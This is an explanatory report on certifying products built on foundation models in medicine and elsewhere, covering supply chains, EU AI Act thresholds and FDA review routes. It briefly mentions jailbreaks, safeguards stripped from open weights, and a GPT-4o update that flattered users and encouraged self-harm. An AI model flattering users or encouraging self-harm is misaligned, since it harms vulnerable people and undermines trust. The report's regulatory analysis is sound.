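# Certifying Foundation Models for Regulated Industries, and Whether Safety Fine-Tuning Holds After Release

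## General-purpose models, safety training and the supply chain

A foundation model, also called a general-purpose model, is a large artificial-intelligence model trained on broad data so that others can adapt it to many uses. The best-known ones take in text, such as a question or a document, and produce an answer. Hospitals, banks and operators of critical services such as power grids build products on these models, which they usually did not train and cannot fully inspect. Before such a product goes into use, a regulator, an independent certifier or an internal risk committee has to approve it. The approver has to judge the work of at least two parties: the developer, which trained the model, and the deployer, which builds or runs the product and is responsible for what it does.

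What either party can vouch for depends on how a model comes into being and how it changes hands.

### From pretraining to product

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers (often billions) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer collects and cleans an enormous body of text and has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of a passage. The training software shifts the weights slightly after each wrong guess. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller models need fewer resources, but still a lot. IBM trained its Granite 4.1 models, which have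 3, 8 and 30 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). An ordinary hospital will not repeat this work, so it starts from a model someone else has trained.

A model that has only been pretrained encodes a great deal of knowledge, but it continues the text it is given, and it may continue a dangerous passage as readily as a harmless one. The developer therefore fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and the training software rewards those that human raters or automatic checks score well. Safety fine-tuning uses the same techniques to make the model refuse harmful requests, express uncertainty and stay within set limits.

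OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the document published alongside the two models, describes the safety measures OpenAI took before releasing their weights. OpenAI first filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the pretraining text. It then taught the models to refuse requests such as those for illicit advice, using deliberative alignment, a method in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before answering. The same training was meant to make them resist jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a refusal, and prioritize instructions from the company running the product over those from its users.

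Training of this kind is only as good as the ratings it uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls human approval a flawed proxy for good behaviour. One of its examples is whether a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls should take warfarin, a drug that prevents clots. Her heart condition is a reason to prescribe it, but her kidney disease and falls raise the risk of internal bleeding. A rater without medical training cannot tell a good answer from a plausible one, and even a doctor needs time to judge.

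Next the developer decides how much of the model to hand over. It may offer only a finished application, such as a chatbot. It may offer an application programming interface (API), through which a deployer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's computers, and it may let the deployer fine-tune the model there too. Or it may release an open-weight model, publishing the weights for anyone to download, run and retrain. "Open source" is usually the wrong term, since most developers don't publish the training data and code. The licence may impose few conditions. OpenAI and IBM, for example, released gpt-oss and Granite 4.1 respectively under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that licences like this grant such broad rights to modify and redistribute that they leave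 hardly any legal room to restrict use.

The deployer may then fine-tune the model again for its own field. When this happens on the developer's service, both parties contribute to the result. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes developers supplying the model and computing power while the downstream firm supplies specialist data, as two firms did when they adapted OpenAI models with their own legal material. With open weights, the deployer can fine-tune the model alone or use a version that a third party has already fine-tuned and posted on a public repository such as Hugging Face. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) assumes that organisations may deploy such models without repeating the original safety training, because repeating it would be too expensive or slow, or because only the original developer knows how it was done. This matters because fine-tuning can weaken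 the safety training, even when the new data are harmless.

The term "base model" can mislead because it means the model before a given round of further training, which differs along the supply chain. IBM's published "base" version is the output of pretraining, but the base model a hospital starts from would normally be the "instruct" version, which has already had safety training.

Finally, the deployer builds the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content filters. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" instead of a "system card", explaining that many other parties would build systems with the models and decide for themselves how to keep them safe.

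### Safeguards in the weights and around them

A safeguard is any measure that prevents harmful output. Some safeguards are built into the model's weights by filtering the pretraining data, which leaves out certain knowledge, or by safety fine-tuning, which shapes how the model responds. Every copy of the model includes these safeguards, but they are learned tendencies rather than firm rules, and clever prompting often defeats them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a public exercise that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

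Other safeguards are part of the surrounding software or depend on the staff who run it. A filter, often itself a model, screens what goes into the main model and what comes out. IBM's Granite Guardian, for example, is a version of the 8-billion-parameter Granite that IBM fine-tuned to flag harmful or false content, and it works alongside any language model. A fixed rule is ordinary program code that might, for example, show the emergency number and stop if a message mentions an overdose. An engineer can read such a rule and test it thoroughly, but it catches only what its author foresaw. In human review, a person checks the model's output before it takes effect. This slows the process, and people tend to trust a machine's answer more than they should.

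Which of these a deployer ends up with depends on the form of release.

| Form of release | Safeguards in the weights | Developer's surrounding safeguards | What the deployer can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished application | Present; only the developer can alter them | Present, under the developer's control | Little beyond rules for its own staff |
| API | Present; only the developer can alter them | Usually present | Its own filters, rules and human review |
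| API with fine-tuning | Present at first; the deployer's fine-tuning can weaken them | Usually present | Its own filters, rules and human review |
| Open weights | Present at first; anyone with a copy can alter them | Absent, unless the deployer installs equivalents | Its own filters, rules and human review |

The last row is easy to overlook. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who holds the weights can trivially switch off filters that come with them. A hospital is more likely to lack filters than to switch them off, because the download may never have included the ones that protected users of the developer's own service. Developers are fairly open about this. OpenAI tells businesses that in some contexts they will need extra safeguards to match the protections of its API. Meta warns in its Llama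 3.1 documentation, which appears in NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct NeMo*, that such models are "not designed to be deployed in isolation". OpenAI also offers a separate open-weight safety classifier, but *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* leaves it to the deployer to decide how, if at all, to act on the classifier's conclusions.

The form of release also determines who can fix a fault. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month and which OpenAI cannot recall. For an approver, the disadvantage of the hospital's copy is that nobody outside can fix it. The advantages are that it can't be changed from outside and that patients' questions can stay on the hospital's own machines.

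### Four kinds of approval

People speak of a product as "approved" when they may mean any of four different things.

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a defined thing meets a defined standard. For example, a laboratory certifies a type of bicycle helmet when it tests the helmet against a published impact standard and lets the maker print a mark inside it. IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* reports that Granite was the first open-weight model family to earn certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI responsibly. Because that standard covers management, the certificate does not establish that a model's answer about, say, warfarin is right.

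Legal authorisation, such as a driving licence, is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the evidence for higher-risk medical devices before permitting their sale.

Supervision continues after a regulator grants permission. For example, a food inspector visits a restaurant every year, looks into the fridges and can order the kitchen shut. Regulators supervise banks in a similar way. An examiner may never approve a particular piece of software, but may still object to how the bank controls it.

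Assurance is evidence and argument that justify confidence in a claim, whether or not they lead to a certificate. A house survey, for example, gives a buyer evidence about the roof and damp, but it grants no legal permission or certification mark. Most of what developers publish about safety is assurance, including the gpt-oss card, in which OpenAI reports tests of its own models. The other three kinds of approval all rely on assurance and are worth little if it is weak.

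### Why a general model is hard to certify

The helmet is easier to certify than a general-purpose model because it has one purpose, must withstand a known range of blows, and does not change after leaving the factory.

A general-purpose model's inputs are open-ended. Older medical software took structured data, such as a blood-pressure reading or a scan in a set format. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) observes that a chatbot accepts free text, and so may receive a combination of symptoms, test results and history that never came up during development. It may also give different answers to the same question. Even a narrow subject has many possible inputs. A list of 1,000 medicines yields 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million sets of three, before accounting for the patient's age or the wording of the question. In *Considerations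 for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper and not guidance, the FDA acknowledged that the usual method of testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs may be impractical because the range is too large, as RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) reports. Testers can still take a sample, but it is harder to determine what conclusions it supports.

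A foundation model also has no single intended use. Certifiers and regulators ask whether a product is safe for a particular use, and the model's developer has deliberately not specified one. IBM describes the use of *granite-4.1-8b* on its model card as a foundation for assistants "across diverse domains". OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b comes close to one of its best closed models of the time on a test of health conversations, but in the same document disclaims any use in diagnosis or treatment. The deployer has to specify the use, which is one reason the FDA regulates devices and not models as such.

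Even then, the product may go beyond its stated use. The FDA gives the example of an app that reports whether the literature mentions an interaction between a herb and a drug that the user enters. If the app is built with conventional software, it only looks up the pair. An app built on a generative model without sufficient controls could carry the same label, but it might invent an interaction or go on to recommend a different combination, which amounts to treatment advice.

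The product can also change after approval. A developer that runs the model on its own computers may replace it, as OpenAI did twice with GPT-4o. The deployer may rewrite the standing instructions that accompany each question, fine-tune the model again, or update the database from which it draws facts. Updating the database changes the answers without changing the model's weights. US quality rules require device makers to verify a design again when it changes. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that a generative product may change continuously, or its performance may drift without any discrete modification, so that nothing triggers the check. The FDA has long held that a manufacturer who builds on off-the-shelf software gives up control over that software's life cycle but is still responsible for the safety of the device.

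### The hospital's medicines assistant

In a hypothetical case, a hospital wants to answer patients' questions about the medicines they take at home, such as whether to take a tablet with food, what to do about a missed dose, or whether a cough syrup is safe to take with the tablet. The hospital downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, choosing the instruct version, which has already had safety training. At two bytes per parameter, the file is about 16 gigabytes, small enough for a single graphics processor in the hospital's own server room.

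The hospital fine-tunes this model on several thousand past questions and its pharmacists' answers. The data are accurate and harmless. Hardly any examples contain a refusal, because patients seldom ask pharmacists for something they should refuse. The hospital then makes the model available on its website, adds a filter and a few fixed rules (a mention of overdose or chest pain brings up the emergency number), and has a pharmacist read a sample of the conversations each week. It states that the assistant is intended to explain medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. The assistant must not choose a drug or change a dose, and it should say when it does not know an answer.

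The company that published the weights is the developer, and the hospital is the deployer. The hospital has the weights and a model card, but not the pretraining data, the safety-training examples or the developer's monitoring. The developer may not know that the hospital is using the model.

The model card for Granite 4.1 8B, a real model of this size, is an example of the paperwork. IBM warns that the model may sometimes produce inaccurate, biased or unsafe responses, urges users to test its safety on their own tasks, and recommends running Granite Guardian alongside it. IBM also reports scores of 95.80, 81.19 and 75.57 on three sets of safety tests. The spread suggests that results depend heavily on which prompts the tester picks. A hospital could put those figures in its approval file, but they would describe the model as it was before the hospital's fine-tuning changed the weights.

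## Deciding what to certify: the model, the finished product or the organisation

Whoever approves the hospital's medicines assistant could certify the developer's published model, the assistant that patients type into, or the way an organisation runs its AI work. The choice determines which evidence counts and what happens to the approval when something changes. When the hospital fine-tunes the model, for instance, it creates a model that nobody has approved, but the assistant's stated purpose stays the same and an organisation's certificate need not change.

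### Approving the model

Approving the model is efficient because thousands of products may rest on it, and a regulator who finds a fault in the model has found it for all of them. The developer also has training records, specialists and money that a hospital lacks. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, makes this case at length. The institute interviewed 20 experts and reviewed the literature to work out how much of the FDA's oversight could carry over to foundation models. It concluded that these models were at least as complex as the FDA's Class III devices, the highest-risk category, and more novel. It therefore wanted models to need approval before reaching the market, with the developer bearing the burden of proof and outside auditors checking the evidence. In critical and high-risk fields it wanted a separate approval for the finished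 application, so it did not expect approval of the model to settle whether a hospital's product is safe.

The institute acknowledged the weaknesses. Compliance could cost so much that only the largest developers survive, and regulators might rely on the industry for expertise they lack. The FDA also judges a device in a narrow context, which a general-purpose model doesn't have.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask what approval regulation needs in order to work. They define it as a regime in which a firm must test its product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step. Drugs suit this regime well because the molecule under review is well defined, the regulator knows who makes it and can see that a trial is under way, and toxicologists know where to look for harm. For example, they have studied liver damage from drugs long enough to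 estimate its probability.

Foundation models fit much less well. Fine-tuning and the surrounding software can both alter a model's behaviour, so it is hard to say when a change creates a new product that needs its own approval. Such changes also make it hard to pool evidence. Regulators can combine the experiences of thousands of patients with the same hip implant, but they may not be able to do this for thousands of hospitals that each use their own altered copy of a model. Testers also tend to look for failures they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell recall that regulators who ran stress tests on financial firms before the 2008 crisis did not imagine a severe enough fall in house prices. The organisations that deploy a model often have neither the expertise nor the access to test it as its developer could. They may also lack the internal structures, such as a compliance department,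 that let a regulator check what they do, especially when the weights are public.

The paper argues that the conditions for approval may not exist yet, not that approval is impossible. It also acknowledges weaknesses in the FDA's system, citing a study of drugs approved in 2008 whose makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further studies five years later. The paper's concern with the unfamiliar harms that the most advanced models might cause is somewhat less relevant in a hospital, where pharmacists know what can go wrong with advice about medicines. But the difficulty of defining what is being regulated applies fully to the hospital. Approval of a model could show that the hospital started with a sound one, but not that the model was still sound after the hospital had retrained it.

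### Approving the finished product

A stated use makes testing manageable. For the medicines assistant, an assessor can write down who will ask, what they are likely to ask and how a wrong answer could harm them, and then have pharmacists grade the replies. The assessor tests what patients will use, which is the fine-tuned weights together with the filter, the overdose rule and the hospital's standing instructions. If fine-tuning has made the model less likely to respond with "I don't know", this test may reveal it.

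In *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, Gilbert and Freyer take roughly this view of health applications built on language models. They want regulators to adapt the rules to the strengths of conversational tools and, in the meantime, to enforce the current rules by removing clearly unsafe products from sale.

The obvious objection to certifying finished products is cost, because if 200 hospitals adapt the same model, there are 200 products to assess. The Harvard Gazette interview *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) points out that some hospitals can afford their own evaluation and monitoring and others cannot, while central regulation may be too slow for such a fast-moving field.

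Another objection, from Stanford Medicine (2025), is that testing before sale suits pills and implants, which stay the same, but not AI tools, which adapt and behave differently with different clinicians and patients. This is overstated for a downloaded model, which only the hospital can change. But patients change and new medicines arrive, so the test results still become outdated.

A statement of intended use binds the hospital but not the patients, who will ask about chest pain or a pregnancy whether or not the assistant is meant for it. An assessor who knows little about how the developer trained the model has to guess which of these questions are dangerous. Even if the assistant passes every test conversation, the assessor can only put an upper bound on the likely failure rate, and that bound depends on how many conversations were tested. Product evidence is still the most relevant kind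 for an approver, because the product is what can harm patients. But the approver also needs evidence from the developer, which knows things about the model that even extensive outside testing would not readily reveal.

### Certifying the organisation

IBM's certificate for Granite is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an AI-management standard published in 2023. An organisation seeking certification first defines which of its activities the certificate will cover. It then assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and chooses controls from a list in the standard, justifying any it leaves out. It also keeps records, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An independent certification body reads the documents, interviews staff and samples the records. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

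The main advantage of certifying the organisation is that the certificate can remain valid when the product changes. If a developer releases a new model or a hospital rewrites its instructions, the product in use may no longer match the one that was approved, but a well-run organisation has a procedure for deciding when to test again. An audit can also find faults that testing the model would miss, such as a failure to read incident reports.

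The audit does not test the model's output, and the organisation sets its own criteria for what is good enough. An auditor can confirm that the hospital ran a safety test after fine-tuning and that a named person accepted the result, without judging whether the test was any good, so a hospital with a lenient test and tidy records could pass. A certificate also applies only within its stated scope. IBM's certificate for Granite covers how IBM manages the development of its models, not what a hospital does with them afterwards. An approver who receives a certificate should read the scope statement and then ask for test results on the version in use.

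The regulation of clinical laboratories shows that oversight of an organisation can go beyond paperwork. Daniel Herman, Jenna Reece and Gary Weissman drew on it in a 2024 commentary about local oversight of medical AI, described by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. A US laboratory needs a certificate to operate. It must also check how a test performs before reporting patients' results and, for many tests, regularly analyse samples whose contents it does not know. If it modifies an FDA-cleared test, it must establish the modified test's performance itself. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, a comparable scheme for hospitals would send the medicines assistant unannounced questions with known answers and treat fine-tuning as a modification that requires new evidence.

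### Licensing software as if it were a clinician

Some physicians and health-policy researchers would borrow from the regulation of people and license clinical AI. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed this in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published in *JAMA* in April 2026. Their proposal concerns systems that plan and carry out clinical tasks without supervision, well beyond explaining a prescription.

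Bergman explained the steps to Penn LDI using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, and pass any relevant specialist examinations. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, as a newly qualified doctor does, while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would receive a licence for a defined set of tasks in that setting, perhaps taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing. The licence would last a year or two, subject to monitoring. A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, would run the scheme.

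An earlier proposal by Eric Bressman and colleagues, from November 2025, would let the licensing authority discipline models. According to Penn LDI, the authority could order a developer to patch a model or add safeguards, and could suspend or revoke the licence. It would also keep a public list of disciplined models. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable under a restricted licence, and the developer would become liable as the system gained autonomy.

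The licence is attractive because it combines a test of competence with a limited use and an expiry date, and because it puts the decision close to the patient. Bergman criticises the Trump administration's voluntary review of powerful models for working at the model layer, when "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer".

But the analogy with doctors is weaker than it looks. Examiners can infer a good deal from a person's marks, because someone who can answer hard questions about kidney disease can usually also notice that a patient is confused. A language model may do very well on examination questions and still mishandle a badly worded message. The FDA has also raised the idea of competency tests, which face the same difficulty. Certifiers would therefore have to rely mainly on the supervised period, and repeat it at each site. Bergman concludes from the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for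 predicting a dangerous reaction to infection, that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results in a hospital's own patients.

Further training changes a model's weights and perhaps its behaviour, so it may no longer be the model that was licensed, whereas a doctor who takes a course is still the same licence-holder. A fault in a model can also appear in every clinic that runs a copy, while a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. In the editorial *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) welcome licensing as more flexible than current regulation and better suited to continuous evaluation, but they see difficulty in deciding who is responsible and doubt whether regulators will have the expertise.

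Oscar Freyer and colleagues described the same idea as a long-term option in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025), they prefer voluntary alternative routes to approval and adaptive routes. In the adaptive routes, regulators would monitor a product's performance in real use and could return it to the ordinary route after misconduct. Both kinds of route seem easier to build, though they too depend on someone collecting honest performance data.

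The value of a licence depends on the body that grants it. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), a draft law that an American advocacy group offers to state legislatures, would set up a licensing board and guarantee a decision within 90 days of a complete application. The board would need a two-thirds vote to restrict what AI may do or to limit entry to the market, so restricting AI would be harder than permitting it. The group's later *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) keeps the 90-day deadline and includes a variant with no governing board. Utah has let an AI system prescribe some drugs. A commentary at Penn LDI objects that this gives a machine an authority that people get only after years of education, supervised training, examinations and licensing.

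### The EU AI Act: duties for models and for products

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties on both the model and the finished product. It also covers the organisation, by requiring the makers of high-risk systems to run a quality-management system. The Act calls the responsible party the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and brings it to market or into use under their own name. A model's developer is therefore its provider. If the hospital were in the EU, it would normally be the provider of the system it had built on that model.

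The developer of a general-purpose model must prepare documentation for companies that want to build on it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its architecture and formats, what builders need to integrate it, and the type, origin and curation of its training data. A separate technical file goes to the EU's AI Office on request. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) place the model's evaluation results in that file, so a hospital using the model has no clear right to see the safety results.

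The deployer may have no right to any of this documentation. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights, architecture and usage information, are exempt from providing either set. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about one-fourteenth of that. The law therefore guarantees the least information to deployers that download small open models, although they also have the least outside help.

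On the product side, the heavy duties apply to two groups of high-risk systems. The first is uses listed in the Act, such as judging a person's creditworthiness. The second is products that already need a third-party assessment under EU safety law, and AI components that keep those products safe. Many medical devices are in the second group, and the medicines assistant would be too if it counted as a device that needs such an assessment. The provider must manage risks, control data quality, keep records, arrange human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy and robustness. The system must undergo a conformity assessment against these requirements before it goes into use.

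For most of the listed uses, "conformity assessment" means that the provider checks its own system, without outside certification. Where medical-device law requires an outside assessor, a notified body (an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products) also checks the system against the AI requirements.

These product duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

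| Date | What applies from or by then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of newly released general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices |
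| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, including older ones |

If a system is already in use when the duties take effect for it, they do not apply until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for a public authority. This gives a hospital a reason to launch a system before that date and then leave the design alone, which may not be good for patients.

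The Omnibus also creates a category of assessor competence for generative systems and systems built on general-purpose models. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months after the amendment took effect. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for medical devices begin, so these bodies will need designation under the AI Act by then.

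Responsibility for a product can also move to another organisation. If the hospital had bought a finished high-risk assistant and then put its own name on it or substantially modified it, the hospital would have become its provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* summary explains that the original provider is then released from its obligations but must still cooperate and hand over the necessary information. The Omnibus introduced a fine for failing to do so. It is less clear what counts as a substantial modification. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank.

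### The one-third rule and the hospital

For models, by contrast, the European Commission's guidelines (2025) include an indicative numerical threshold. The Commission considers a modifier to be the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is met if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. Even a modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case the heavier duties apply.

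To apply the rule to the hospital, we can use the standard estimate that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose the hospital tunes all 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, and the developer trained the original model on 15 trillion, as IBM did with Granite 4.1. The hospital's figure is deliberately high, since several thousand questions and answers would probably come to one or two million tokens.

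| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's fine-tuning | 6 × 8 billion × 100 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Original pretraining | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Threshold | One third of pretraining | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Threshold if the original figure is unknown | One third of 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |

The threshold is 50,000 times the compute of the hospital's fine-tuning. The number of parameters is the same on both sides and cancels out, so the rule compares only tokens, and the hospital would have to train on more than 5 trillion of them to exceed the threshold. Even the fixed threshold is about 7,000 times the hospital's compute. The Commission set the thresholds this high deliberately. Its FAQ says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and the guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently qualify. The guidelines are not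 legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The rule is reasonable for some purposes. An engineer can estimate computation in advance, and a very large training run probably involves a lot of new data, which matters for copyright and for the public summary of training content. But computation is a poor indicator of whether a model has become less safe. The guidelines are based on the expectation that a lot of further training will change a model significantly. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean that a little training changes a model only a little. Safety fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computation used for pretraining, so there is no reason to think that undoing it would take a third of the total, and small datasets can erode it.

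A count of operations also doesn't measure what the model learned in training. Training on a hundred million tokens of careful refusals takes as much computation as training on a hundred million tokens in which the model never refuses. Some changes that matter for safety need almost no computation, such as merging the weights with those of another model, or none at all, such as removing a filter.

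A defender of the Act could reply that the one-third rule was only meant to allocate duties for models, and that the product rules will catch a loss of safety. If the medicines assistant is high-risk, the hospital must show that the whole system is accurate and robust, however little computation it used. This is a good answer for high-risk products, but it does not help with others. The AI Act's own requirements for medical devices are also still more than a year and a half away, although medical-device law already applies.

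It also leaves open a gap that Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) found in the guidelines. When a modification stays below the threshold, neither the Act nor the guidelines make clear who must ensure that the modified model complies, and possibly nobody has to update its documentation. An assessor may then have only the developer's original model card to rely on. The remedy is to ask the hospital for the results of safety tests that it ran after its last round of fine-tuning, on the exact weights it will use to answer patients.

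## Medicine: taking a product built on a language model through FDA review

The FDA reviews finished products, so a company that wanted to sell something like the hospital's medicines assistant in the United States would submit the whole assistant and a stated use for it. The FDA calls the applicant the manufacturer, even if another company trained the model. The manufacturer has to work out whether its software is a medical device, which of three routes to market it must take, how much harm the product could do, and what evidence the reviewers will want. The law on devices and routes is well established, but the FDA is still deciding what evidence to ask for when a product can hold an open-ended conversation.

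### Whether the software is a medical device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease, whatever technology it uses. A language model that drafts appointment letters is not a device, but the same weights become part of one when a company builds them into a product that tells patients how much insulin to take. Congress has excluded some software, including administrative tools, tools that encourage a healthy lifestyle, and certain tools that advise clinicians who can check the reasoning. That last exclusion covers only tools for professionals, so an assistant for patients would not qualify.

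The medicines assistant is close to the line between patient education, which the FDA generally leaves alone, and treatment. It is providing education when it repeats the leaflet's advice to take a tablet with food. Telling a particular patient to skip tonight's tablet because she took two this morning looks much more like treatment. The hospital has declared that the assistant must not change a dose, but that helps only if the assistant complies.

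Many companies deliberately keep their products outside FDA regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work. In 2024 the diabetes company Dexcom added a generative feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that turns a user's data into wellness recommendations. Dexcom says it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA. A product's presence on the market therefore does not show that the FDA has examined it.

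### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most Class I devices need no review before sale. For the rest there are three main routes:

- **510(k) clearance:** the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate.
- **De Novo classification:** the manufacturer of a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, and no predicate, asks the FDA to create a category for it, and later devices can then use it as a predicate.
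- **Premarket approval:** the manufacturer of a Class III device shows directly, usually with clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

All three lead to legal authorisation, and none of them to a certificate for the model.

Products built on language models are difficult to match with a predicate. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none yet that uses generative AI. A manufacturer whose product answers open-ended medical questions would struggle to find a predicate that does the same, and would probably need the De Novo route. Alternatively, it could present the conversation as a new way of operating an older kind of device. The FDA has also given "breakthrough" designation to a handful of generative tools, including two that draft radiology reports. This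 designation gives a manufacturer more contact with reviewers and priority in the queue, but not permission to sell.

### The FDA's risk grid

The best guide to the FDA's thinking about evidence is its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither final nor draft guidance. The FDA states that it is not proposing a policy or announcing what evidence it will expect in applications, and it leaves open whether its existing legal powers cover the approaches it describes. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in general in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years after that. A manufacturer applying now can use the new paper to guess what reviewers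 will ask, but cannot claim to comply with it.

The FDA is considering placing each function of a product on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts, from offering information without steering the user, to directing the user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The more independent the function and the worse the possible harm, the more evidence the FDA would want. Using a language model does not by itself move a function up the grid.

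Innolitics, a consultancy that helps manufacturers through FDA review, describes the FDA's examples in its detailed account, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A cardiovascular risk score is non-directive information. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department and advising on a change to long-acting insulin both rank high, although the device only supplies words. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

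Manufacturers can't move a product down the grid by adding a disclaimer, because the FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance. An instruction that ends with "talk to your doctor" would be just as directive without it. The FDA might rank a function as more consequential when patients use it, because they usually can't check the answer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency raises a similar question about devices that generalists use in place of specialists. The FDA would also look at whole conversations, because a chat can begin with general information and become more directive with each turn.

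The medicines assistant would fall in several places on this grid, depending on the question. Whether to take a tablet with food is usually a low-risk question. A question about a missed dose of warfarin carries more risk, because the assistant would be directing an action and a mistake could cause a bleed or a clot. The pharmacist's weekly reading of sample conversations would provide little supervision here, because the patient will have acted on the answer days earlier. The hospital would do best to base its testing on the most dangerous thing the assistant can plausibly be led to do, even if few patients ask about it.

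Lenz compares the two axes to ISO 14971, an international standard under which manufacturers assess the probability and severity of harm. The comparison is useful but inexact, because a device's independence is only one influence on the probability of harm. A supervised device that gets one answer in ten wrong may well do more harm than an autonomous one that gets one in a million wrong. The grid therefore helps the FDA decide how much evidence to demand, but it does not measure how safe a product is. Manufacturers also cannot work out their obligations from the grid because, as Covington points out, the FDA has not said how much evidence it requires for each part or how the grid relates to Classes I to III.

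### Testing the product as patients will use it

Nobody can test every question a patient might ask, so the FDA is considering an approach modelled on medical training, like the proposals to license clinical AI. A device would first be benchmarked on large sets of prepared test cases outside the clinic, the equivalent of examinations. Clinical confirmation would then correspond to supervised practice, and monitoring in use to reassessment.

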